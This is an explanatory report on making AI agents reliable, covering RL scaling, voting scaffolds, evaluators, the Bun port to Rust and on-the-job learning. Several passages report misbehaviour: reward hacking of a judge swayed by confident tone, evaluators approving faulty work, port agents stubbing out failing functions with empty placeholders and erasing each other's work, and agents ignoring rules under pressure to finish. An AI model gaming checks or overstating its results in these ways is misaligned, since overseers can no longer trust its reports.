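Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what further training buys. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights to solve maths problems in a single reply. They measured its success rate R on 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted an S-shaped curve:

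R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute at which half the total gain is reached, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

The ceiling matters most for reliability. With their best recipe it was 0.61, so if the curve is right, no amount of further training would get this model above 61% on these problems. A low ceiling can come from the training software rather than the network. A rounding problem had kept an earlier version at 0.52, because the software that generated attempts and the software that updated the weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the last layer fixed most of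 the damage. The rule for updating the weights and the size of the model also affected the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later editions cover this work, reports that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. The order of the training problems mainly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling.

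Progress towards the ceiling slows down. Once training is well past the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/Cᴮ, where C is compute. Closing nine tenths of that gap takes about ten times as much compute if B is 1, and about three times as much if B is 2.

Companies describe steadier returns. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed MAI-Thinking-1's training for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, meaning each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the same pattern. These gains must shrink before scores reach 100%, and over a limited range a log-linear trend looks much like the middle of an S-curve.

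Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The model trained on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code levelled off. Predictions were good for maths but less accurate for coding and planning. Neither this study nor that of Khatri and colleagues trained agents on long tasks, where the curves could look quite different.

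Toby Ord, whose half-life model appeared earlier, was more pessimistic in October 2025. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much reasoning per question, or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He also argued that reinforcement learning had helped mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning. In one of his examples, the trained model used about 30 times as many tokens, and the extra tokens raised its score more than training did at a fixed length. If he is right, most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the agent.

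Ord also argued that the early gains had required little extra compute only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought leading developers were close to that point.

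His estimates have weaknesses. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and most of the data came from one kind of maths test. The estimates also assume a fixed training recipe, although Khatri and colleagues raised their performance ceiling by nine points with more precise arithmetic. Training can make reasoning shorter as well as longer. When Meta penalised thinking time, its model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

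Training should sometimes make an agent's attempts longer. An agent that has learned to rerun the test writes more tokens than one that hasn't, and under Ord's accounting, any resulting improvement would count as an effect of length. Xiaomi gained 14 points on a software benchmark for $2.6 million, which suggests that reinforcement learning was still good value for at least one developer in 2026. Ord's argument about costs is strongest for a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

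### New abilities or more dependable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches models anything new. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems, using pass@k to see which problems each model could solve at all. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it.

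Suppose a model solves every problem in a set 5% of the time, and training turns it into one that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 80%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 80%. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but had left it unable to find some others it could find before. When they read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

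*ProRL*, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, trained models for much longer and reported the opposite, that they came to solve a wider range of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects in the same models. After maths training, most benchmarks showed the pattern Yue and colleagues described. But on BoxNet, a task the original model could rarely do, their Qwen3 model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding code to the training problems reversed the direction of the change.

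Over 240 questions with 16 attempts each, the trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question than the original model, 2.66 compared with 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the original model had not used on that question. These strategies may not have been new to the original model, because a strategy it used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

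Even a gain in pass@1024 doesn't prove that training taught a model to solve new problems. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. Training that raises its success rate to 1% makes a solution within 1,024 attempts almost certain, even though the model could already solve the problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that training can widen or narrow a model's range just by changing how often it picks each strategy.

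Training on agent tasks may preserve or even widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might take models beyond their original range. Cursor reports that, on coding tasks kept out of the training set, its model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout training. Meta saw the success rates within one attempt (pass@1) and within 16 attempts (pass@16) rise together, and interprets this as better reliability with no loss of variety. But 16 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones.

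Training a model to succeed regularly at tasks it used to complete only occasionally provides most of what someone needs from a dependable agent. A company that pays invoices automatically gains nothing from a model that gets each one right once in 20 tries. If training raises the success rate on each invoice from 5% to 95%, the chance of getting eight in a row right rises from practically zero to 66%.

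Because errors accumulate over long tasks, training that makes an agent more reliable at steps it can already do can let it finish tasks it almost always failed before. For an agent that can't recover from mistakes, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing a 100-step job from 0.6% to 90%.

Because of the narrowing, running the trained model again doesn't help with the problems it can no longer solve, although users can at least find out which ones those are. More training has also not yet made agents consistent in practice. In the Princeton study, outcome consistency barely improved over two years in which developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

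### Work that no program can check

So far the rewards have come from tests and known answers. In *A Bear Case*, a forecast from early 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He expected it to produce tools that are reliable on some fixed tasks but fail badly outside them. He thought using AI models as judges might help, but only by a fixed amount.

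The evidence on whether skills carry over to other tasks is mixed. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, maths training always improved maths, but its effect on other tasks depended on the model. On many of them, training on the same maths problems raised the scores of either Qwen3 or Gemma 3 and lowered those of the other. The gain on BoxNet shows that maths training can improve planning, but it is little evidence that such training would improve legal briefs, because a program can check a BoxNet plan and can't check a brief in the same way.

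Results from open-ended work fit Ruthenis's prediction better. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering and bad at experimental design. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. But the models could equally have failed because developers had given them little training on such work.

To train on it directly, developers need a substitute for the test. One option is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model checks one at a time, such as whether a legal brief cites the right statute and answers the other side's best argument. Another is a learned judge, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers were using learned judges for chatbots by 2022, before reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards became common, so Ruthenis's doubt is about how much such judges can improve a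 model.

A judge's mistakes do the most harm on hard tasks, where good work is rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's briefs are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Of 10,000 briefs, it accepts 95 good ones and 495 bad ones, so 84% of the rewards go to bad briefs. If the mistakes are random, training still favors good briefs, because a good brief is 19 times as likely as a bad one to earn a reward. If the judge regularly accepts bad briefs because of some feature, such as a confident tone, the model learns to produce that feature, which is a form of reward hacking.

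The automated referee in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment never recommended acceptance. If its verdicts had been used as rewards of 1 or 0, every draft would have received 0, leaving GRPO without the differences in reward it needs for training. A score out of ten could have separated bad drafts from worse ones. But the agents had responded to the referee's criticisms by adding caveats, and training on its scores might only have made them better at that, not at designing experiments.

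In 2026 Cursor trained a model using tests, softer rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor also had to watch for new habits and adjust the rewards, for example when the model began to put long stretches of reasoning into code comments. This suggests that developers can train for qualities that tests miss, as long as someone keeps checking the results. It is weaker evidence about work with no tests, because tests still decided whether the model's code was correct. A better test of Ruthenis's prediction would be to train an agent on briefs or research designs graded with a rubric, then have experts who had never seen the rubric compare its work with the original model's.

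### Training environments

Every attempt needs an environment with files, tools and some way to judge the result. Developers normally reset the environment afterwards, so the agent doesn't have to deal with the effects of mistakes it made a week earlier, as it would in a long job.

Training uses up tasks quickly. Cursor never trains on the same task twice. Without repeating tasks, a 500-step run at Xiaomi's rate of 1,568 tasks per step would need 784,000 tasks. A task also stops being useful once the model always completes it, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task. Cursor therefore uses more of the harder tasks later in training, choosing them by signs such as how many turns earlier attempts took.

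The variety of training attempts may matter as much as their number. *RAGEN* kept the number of attempts per update fixed and got better results on an unfamiliar version of Sokoban by spreading them over more starting positions. Success was 20% with 32 attempts per position and 25% with four. With only one, it fell to 22%, presumably because the model had no other attempt from the same position to compare.

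Realistic tasks are harder to build than short, fully described ones. Tasks in Cursor's own benchmark, which come from its engineers' work, require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The median request is only 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public ones. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The cause is a bug in a separate tool that translates the code, and the logs contain unrelated, misleading warnings. An agent trained only on short, fully described bugs would get little practice at this kind of work.

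Mistakes in the checks are another problem. Even a widely used benchmark can contain many errors, as the faulty airline tasks in tau-bench show. A faulty check gives a wrong score in an evaluation, but in training it can teach the model to do the wrong thing.

The environment also determines which failures an agent can learn from. If a tool never times out during training, an agent that would ignore time-outs loses no reward. The designer can make a fault that occurs once in 1,000 real tasks occur in half of all training attempts, and most groups of attempts will then contain both successes and failures for the model to learn from. This makes rare failures much easier to train on, but only those the designer has thought of.

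## Checking and recovery by software around the model

Training reduces errors but hasn't eliminated them, so developers also try to stop the remaining errors from reaching the final result. Hardware engineers have done this for decades. For example, memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so computers store extra bits to detect and correct these changes. The simplest equivalent for an agent is software that asks the model for each step several times and uses the most common answer.

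Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and any error is fatal. A single run succeeds about 0.004% of the time. If the software takes three answers per step and goes with the majority, a step fails only when at least two answers are wrong. For independent errors, the probability of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

and the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps rises to about 74%.

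Now suppose the model's error rate is still 1%, but one error in ten is shared, so that on one step in 1,000 every answer is wrong in the same way.

| Answers per step | Success over 1,000 steps, independent errors | Success, one error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |

More votes can't raise the last column above 37%, the chance that the task contains no step with a shared error. Shared errors are easy to produce. If the prompt contains only last month's exchange rate, every voter will use it to convert the invoice.

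### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Most of the reasoning models in the Apple study had failed on this puzzle before nine discs.

The MAKER system calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the software copies both into the next prompt.

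No call contains the earlier answers, so the method avoids the problem seen in Sinha and colleagues' dictionary test, where earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same one-step method on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, gives this as the method's advantage. In MAKER's trials, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of discs grew.

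For each move, the software collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If one in 1,000 answers is wrong, which is roughly the rate for answers of normal length, a lead of two would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%.

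The software also discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused early on and kept repeating itself. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they accounted for many of the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

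With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without trained reasoning, the system made every move correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total, but Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using this model still saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Some reasoning models would have cost more even with only one call per move.

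The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At one error per 1,000 answers, a billion steps would need a lead of four instead of three, so a task a thousand times as long would cost about 1,300 times as much. The cost rises much faster if each call has to cover several steps. If c is the price of a one-step answer, s the number of steps in the task and m the number of steps per call, the expected cost is about

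c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1))

At 99% accuracy per step and the same lead k, running 100 steps per call instead of one multiplies the cost by 2.7. Running 1,000 steps per call instead of one multiplies it by about 23,000, because two long answers almost never agree on every step.

A shared error came close to ruining the run at move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. The position listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model read one list from the wrong end and took disc 14, not disc 2, for the top disc. Some of these answers then added a disc to the front of that list and others to the end, which split the wrong votes. The right answer won because the model gave it more often than any single wrong answer. If the model had given the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead would have cut the chance of a correct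 move from 40% to 23%.

### Tasks that suit voting

The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and everything the model needs for the next move fits in a few lines. Each move has one right answer, and every correct voter writes it the same way, so a program can count votes by comparing text. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the whole puzzle in a moment. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out instructions, and deliberately did not test whether it can devise a strategy.

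Two programmers can fix the same bug correctly with no lines in common, so exact comparison would find no majority among good fixes. The software would need another model to judge which answers are equivalent, and that model can also be wrong. A bug fix may also depend on a detail in any of several hundred files, and nobody knows in advance which files to put in the prompt.

In a second experiment, Meyerson and colleagues began to address tasks without a ready-made plan. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and reached 95% on six-digit ones, and more votes made it more accurate. This shows a model can sometimes find the steps itself. However, the answers were still exact numbers, and the paper leaves open whether there are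 important problems that nobody can split up this way. Research design may be one such problem. Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped good hypotheses after inadequate tests, and voting on each small step would not necessarily have led them to go back.

### Plans, notes and separate checkers

Scaffolds for long projects usually divide the work more loosely. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser's write-up, describes one that Anthropic published in November 2025 for requests such as "build a clone of Slack". A first agent uses the request to write a list of features, a progress file, a set-up script and a record of which features pass their tests. It also sets up Git, which keeps earlier versions of the code. A second agent then builds one feature at a time and updates the files for the next session.

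Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that anyone can build a basic long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file of tasks. In his view, most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes such agents secure, recoverable and easy to monitor.

The files let each session start with an empty context, and they partly make up for the model's inability to learn from the previous session. According to an Anthropic engineer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the empty context because it tended to wrap up work too early as its context filled up, which the company calls "context anxiety". Shortening the history did not stop this, so the scaffold cleared the context completely and started a new session with only the information in a written handover.

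The same engineer found that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so the next scaffold had a separate evaluator. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a builder agent wrote the program, and the evaluator opened it in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for calling it finished, and one stage had 27 of them.

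The separate evaluator was still too lenient in early runs. It found real faults, decided they were unimportant, and approved the work. The engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds until its verdicts were reasonable, but it still missed bugs in less obvious features.

Missed faults limit what checking can achieve. Suppose a project has ten stages and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, it completes the project 35% of the time. With a perfect check and unlimited retries, it would always succeed. If the check misses a fifth of the failures, it accepts two bad attempts for every 90 correct ones. The chance that all ten accepted stages are right is then about 80%, and for a hundred stages it falls to 11%.

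The engineer asked this scaffold and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's version looked fine, but characters in the game ignored the controls. The scaffold's version was playable, although a wall blocked the way through one level, and it cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one request, and the engineer who built the scaffold judged the results. The same money would also have paid for 20 attempts by the single agent, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of spending more.

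For web design, where no test exists, the engineer gave the evaluator written criteria for qualities such as originality. The evaluator's scores generally rose from one revision to the next, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

### Recovery from crashes

Some failures on long jobs are not caused by the model's decisions. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. During that time the agent's process may restart, a call to the supplier may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

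Durable execution is a way of writing programs that survive a crash. The software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again but reads the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating those steps. The ordering agent therefore doesn't ask the manager for the same approval twice. But if the crash comes after the supplier accepts the order and before the software records it, the software will send the order again, so the supplier needs a way to recognise the duplicate, such as a unique order number.

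Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar change to the company's own service. At first, one container (an isolated environment on a server) held the scaffold, the agent's files and the session log, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log elsewhere, so that a new copy of the scaffold can read it and continue from the last event. If the container with the files fails, the model receives a tool-call error and can request a new container. The log also keeps whatever the scaffold has cut from the model's context, so the agent can look up details that a summary left out.

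Saved state would have prevented some of the trouble in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where a bug kept resetting the agents' sessions, but it would not have improved the experimental designs. Durable execution preserves wrong decisions as well as right ones. If the agent misreads a quote and orders 10,000 bolts instead of 1,000, the software records a completed order and restores that record after every crash. A sound decision can also go out of date during a long wait, for instance if the supplier raises the price after the manager has approved the old one. Prakash therefore treats durability and correctness as separate problems.

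### The port of Bun to Rust

The most impressive published use of such a scaffold is probably the translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

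Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, which wrote them into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated, two reviewed and one applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the compiler had accepted code that freed memory another library was still using and would later free again, and a reviewer noticed the error.

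At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, and the process went wrong several times. Within minutes of starting, agents ran Git commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

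Bun's tests showed that the new version worked, which none of this would have done. The tests are written in TypeScript, which does not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could run on both versions. A full run makes over a million checks. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the translation once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were skipped. The model's work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

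The translation broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, and the team has fixed them all. Most of the faults came from code that looks identical in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also performed a necessary step. Zig always runs such a line, but release builds leave out the Rust version the agents chose, so the step was skipped. The translator and reviewers all used the same model, so they were likely to miss the same mistakes in look-alike code. The test suite missed these faults too.

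According to Sumner, Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since June and hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release, which supports the first half of that claim.

Few projects have such good conditions. The old program defined correct behaviour in every detail, a large set of tests already existed, and the agents could break things for days without affecting users. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing the process when it failed. The port is strong evidence that a good scaffold and a skilled supervisor can get dependable results from agents that individually make many mistakes, but much weaker evidence of what those agents would have produced without him.

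### Is reliable agency already latent in the models?

Some people make the stronger claim that models from 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, could already support very reliable agents on long tasks with only better scaffolds and more computation per task. They think agent developers rely too much on a single attempt by the model. A scaffold could instead split the context into pieces of about 1,000 tokens and have a small model check, for each piece, whether the answer took it into account. If the answer had missed a piece, the scaffold would request several new answers or a closer review.

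MAKER is good evidence for a version of this claim, because the right software let a small, cheap model make a million moves, which it could not have done in one attempt. Cognizant (2025), the company behind most of that work, describes this as scaling reliability instead of model size.

The proposed check on the context is less convincing. A 50,000-token context would need 50 checks per answer, and if each had a 2% chance of a false alarm, 64% of good answers would trigger at least one. The check also finds only omissions, so it would not catch an agent that takes account of every document it has read and still chooses a bad experiment.

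Developers have been looking for such a scaffold since AutoGPT in 2023, with a great deal of money at stake. Their failure to find one is some evidence that it can't be built, but less than it seems, because a company that expects a better model in a few months has little reason to spend a year perfecting the software around the current one. Anthropic's engineers reported that the context resets they had built for Sonnet 4.5 were "dead weight" by Opus 4.5, which no longer stopped early. With Opus 4.6, the engineer behind the game-making scaffold also stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator check it only once, at the end.

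Those changes suggest that better models can do some of the work scaffolds used to do. But the planner and evaluator remained useful, and the evaluator helped most on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone. As models improve, people give them harder tasks, so scaffolds may stay useful even as their parts change. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* goes further, claiming that a decent model with a great scaffold beats a great model with a bad one, though he bases this on his own experience. Scaffolds can still make a large difference to a leading model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

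A fair test of the claim would keep a 2025 model fixed, let people improve only the software, and measure the results on long tasks they hadn't seen while building it. Without such a test, the claim is well supported for procedures with exact checks and speculative for work that depends on judgement. The Bun port doesn't establish the claim, because Sumner used one of the newest models available and describes the project as the "bleeding edge" of what was possible.

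## Memory and learning on the job

A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a correction someone gives an agent today can affect next month's work only if the scaffold puts the correction back into the prompt or someone retrains the model.

Suppose an agent books invoices for a company. In week one it charges a £6,000 annual software subscription entirely to January, and an accountant tells it to spread annual subscriptions over the 12 months they cover. In week six, an invoice arrives for a one-year maintenance contract on the office lifts. It doesn't contain the word "subscription", but the accountant's reason still applies. The agent could book it correctly through any of four mechanisms that people call memory.

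### One correction, four mechanisms

The correction may still be in the context window, where the model's attention layers can draw on it. In-context learning means adapting to information in the input without changing the weights. It works immediately, and the model has the accountant's exact words. But an agent that processes 200,000 tokens a day fills a million-token window in five working days. By week six the full history would exceed five million tokens, and the scaffold would have compacted it several times.

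Alternatively, the agent can write the rule in a file, which takes a dozen tokens. The note helps in week six only if the agent wrote it down, the scaffold retrieves it, the model recognises that it covers a maintenance contract, and the model follows it. If each of these four steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, the agent books the invoice correctly 81% of the time. A search for "maintenance" could easily miss a note about subscriptions. A note that also recorded the accountant's reason would be more useful.

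The developer could also collect corrections from its customers and train a new version of the model every month. A version released in week five might have the rule in its weights. But another customer may charge small subscriptions to a single month, and training one shared model on both companies' corrections would teach it contradictory rules. Periodic retraining suits lessons that apply to every customer, such as asking each company how it treats prepaid costs.

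Finally, software could adjust the weights of the company's own copy of the model on the evening of the correction. The agent would then not need to search for the rule in week six, and the rule would take up no space in the prompt. If the update worked well, the model would treat the maintenance contract as it now treats subscriptions. But a bad update might make the model spread every invoice over 12 months, and nobody could find the fault by reading a file.

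### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that companies can't use models as employees mainly because models don't learn on the job. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His argument has four premises.

1. People become valuable at work mainly through practice. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements.
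2. Models don't improve this way. They can adapt within a session, but they lose what they learned when it ends.
3. Written notes can't replace practice. Patel imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No student would learn to play.
4. Developers can't train every skill in advance, because too many skills are specific to one workplace.

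*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) illustrates the fourth premise with a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do this, but they would have to train it again for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and again for the biologist's next small task.

Patel concluded in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

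The third premise is the weakest. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, whereas the accountant's rule fits in a sentence. In Patel's more relevant example, Claude Code undid an optimisation they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have included the reason. Patel also reports that a model began to suggest good paragraphs after he rewrote one of its bad ones. A scaffold could have saved the rewritten paragraph for the next session. Some of what a model learns from practice can therefore be saved as examples, even when nobody can state it as a rule.

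His argument is also more about usefulness than reliability. Companies depend on a payroll program every month even though it never learns. Learning matters for reliability when an agent keeps making an error that someone has already corrected, or when the job changes.

### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that people and models differ in degree, not in kind. He said people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), with a little reinforcement learning, would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

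Greenblatt added that agents usually failed for other reasons. In mid-2025 they couldn't do what a programmer does in three hours, and a programmer's first three hours involve little learning on the job. That point has weakened since. As agents become able to do a day's work, a larger share of their failures may come from not knowing what a programmer learns in six months on the job.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected developers to close the gap gradually by fine-tuning models every week and later every day, using more and more data from agents' work. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, mostly because he expected AI systems to be speeding up AI research by then.

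Broad training can also reduce how much an agent has to learn on the job. A model trained on enough bookkeeping would already know that accountants normally spread prepaid costs over the period they cover, and might never have needed the correction. It would still have to learn anything specific to the company, such as a minimum amount for applying the rule.

Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the most ambitious version of this reply. If training on millions of tasks makes a model learn quickly within a session, and the context window grows until it can hold six months of work, the weights may never need to change. Patel objects that the stored context can't keep growing with every user and every month. He also argues that compressing experience into weights helps people generalise from it. The first objection is sound for a complete record, but a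 dozen-token note adds almost nothing to the context. The second relies on an analogy with human brains, and only experiments can show whether it holds for language models.

### How well agents learn from context and notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve over a series of related problems. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format.

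To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, was also one of the simplest. It had a gain of 25.4%, compared with 18.2% for the same model with a notepad that it updated after each step. A more elaborate system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often failed to correct wrong early conclusions despite feedback, and those with the full history relied too much on recent problems.

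The remaining 75% isn't all failure to learn, because even a perfect learner would need some queries to find out how the database works. The comparison also favours the agent that kept its whole history, because forty short problems produce far less text than six weeks of invoices, and so much less of the difficulty that notes are meant to solve. *PAST-Bench* (2026) avoids this by clearing the context between sessions, so a rule or correction can help later only if the agent stored it.

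Results on notes alone vary widely. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections and records of tool use into rules, and adds a rule to the prompt when a situation matches the rule's trigger. Across several models, agents followed the stored rules 93% to 97% of the time on average, and the final version of the system passed every test of applying a rule to a new case. These results are very good, but they come from 71 scenarios the project created itself, with a language model as the judge.

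Agents that choose their own notes can do much worse. *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark of small grid puzzles, repeats each kind of puzzle after a gap with new inputs, and penalizes the agent for wrong answers and demonstrations. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, one scaffold retrieved its notes on at least 174 of 175 repeats but did not reduce its penalties, because the notes contained only general advice. Scaffolds told to keep one working program per puzzle avoided between 17% and 62% of the penalties that learning could have prevented. Developers could train agents to decide what to write down.

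An agent can also write down a rule correctly and still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces that contained rules. The agents broke rules they found in the environment more often than the same rules stated by the user, mostly after they had read the rule and written it down. The scaffold's pressure to finish the task added violations. The accounting agent could likewise have the rule in its notes and ignore it to close the month's books.

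Replacing a long history with organised notes sometimes seems to help. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that plays a card game with hundreds of decisions and builds a new, short prompt for each decision. It won three games out of ten without stored experience and six out of ten with a library of tactical rules. This is weak evidence, because two equally good agents would differ by at least three wins over ten games each about a quarter of the time.

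### Agents that are never reset

Most benchmarks, like training environments, reset the context and files after every task, but an agent's mistakes at work carry over to later tasks. If the accounting agent saves a spreadsheet with a wrong exchange rate in week two, the spreadsheet is still there after its context is cleared in week three. An agent that leaves such an error behind in 2% of its tasks has a 64% chance of leaving at least one over 50 tasks.

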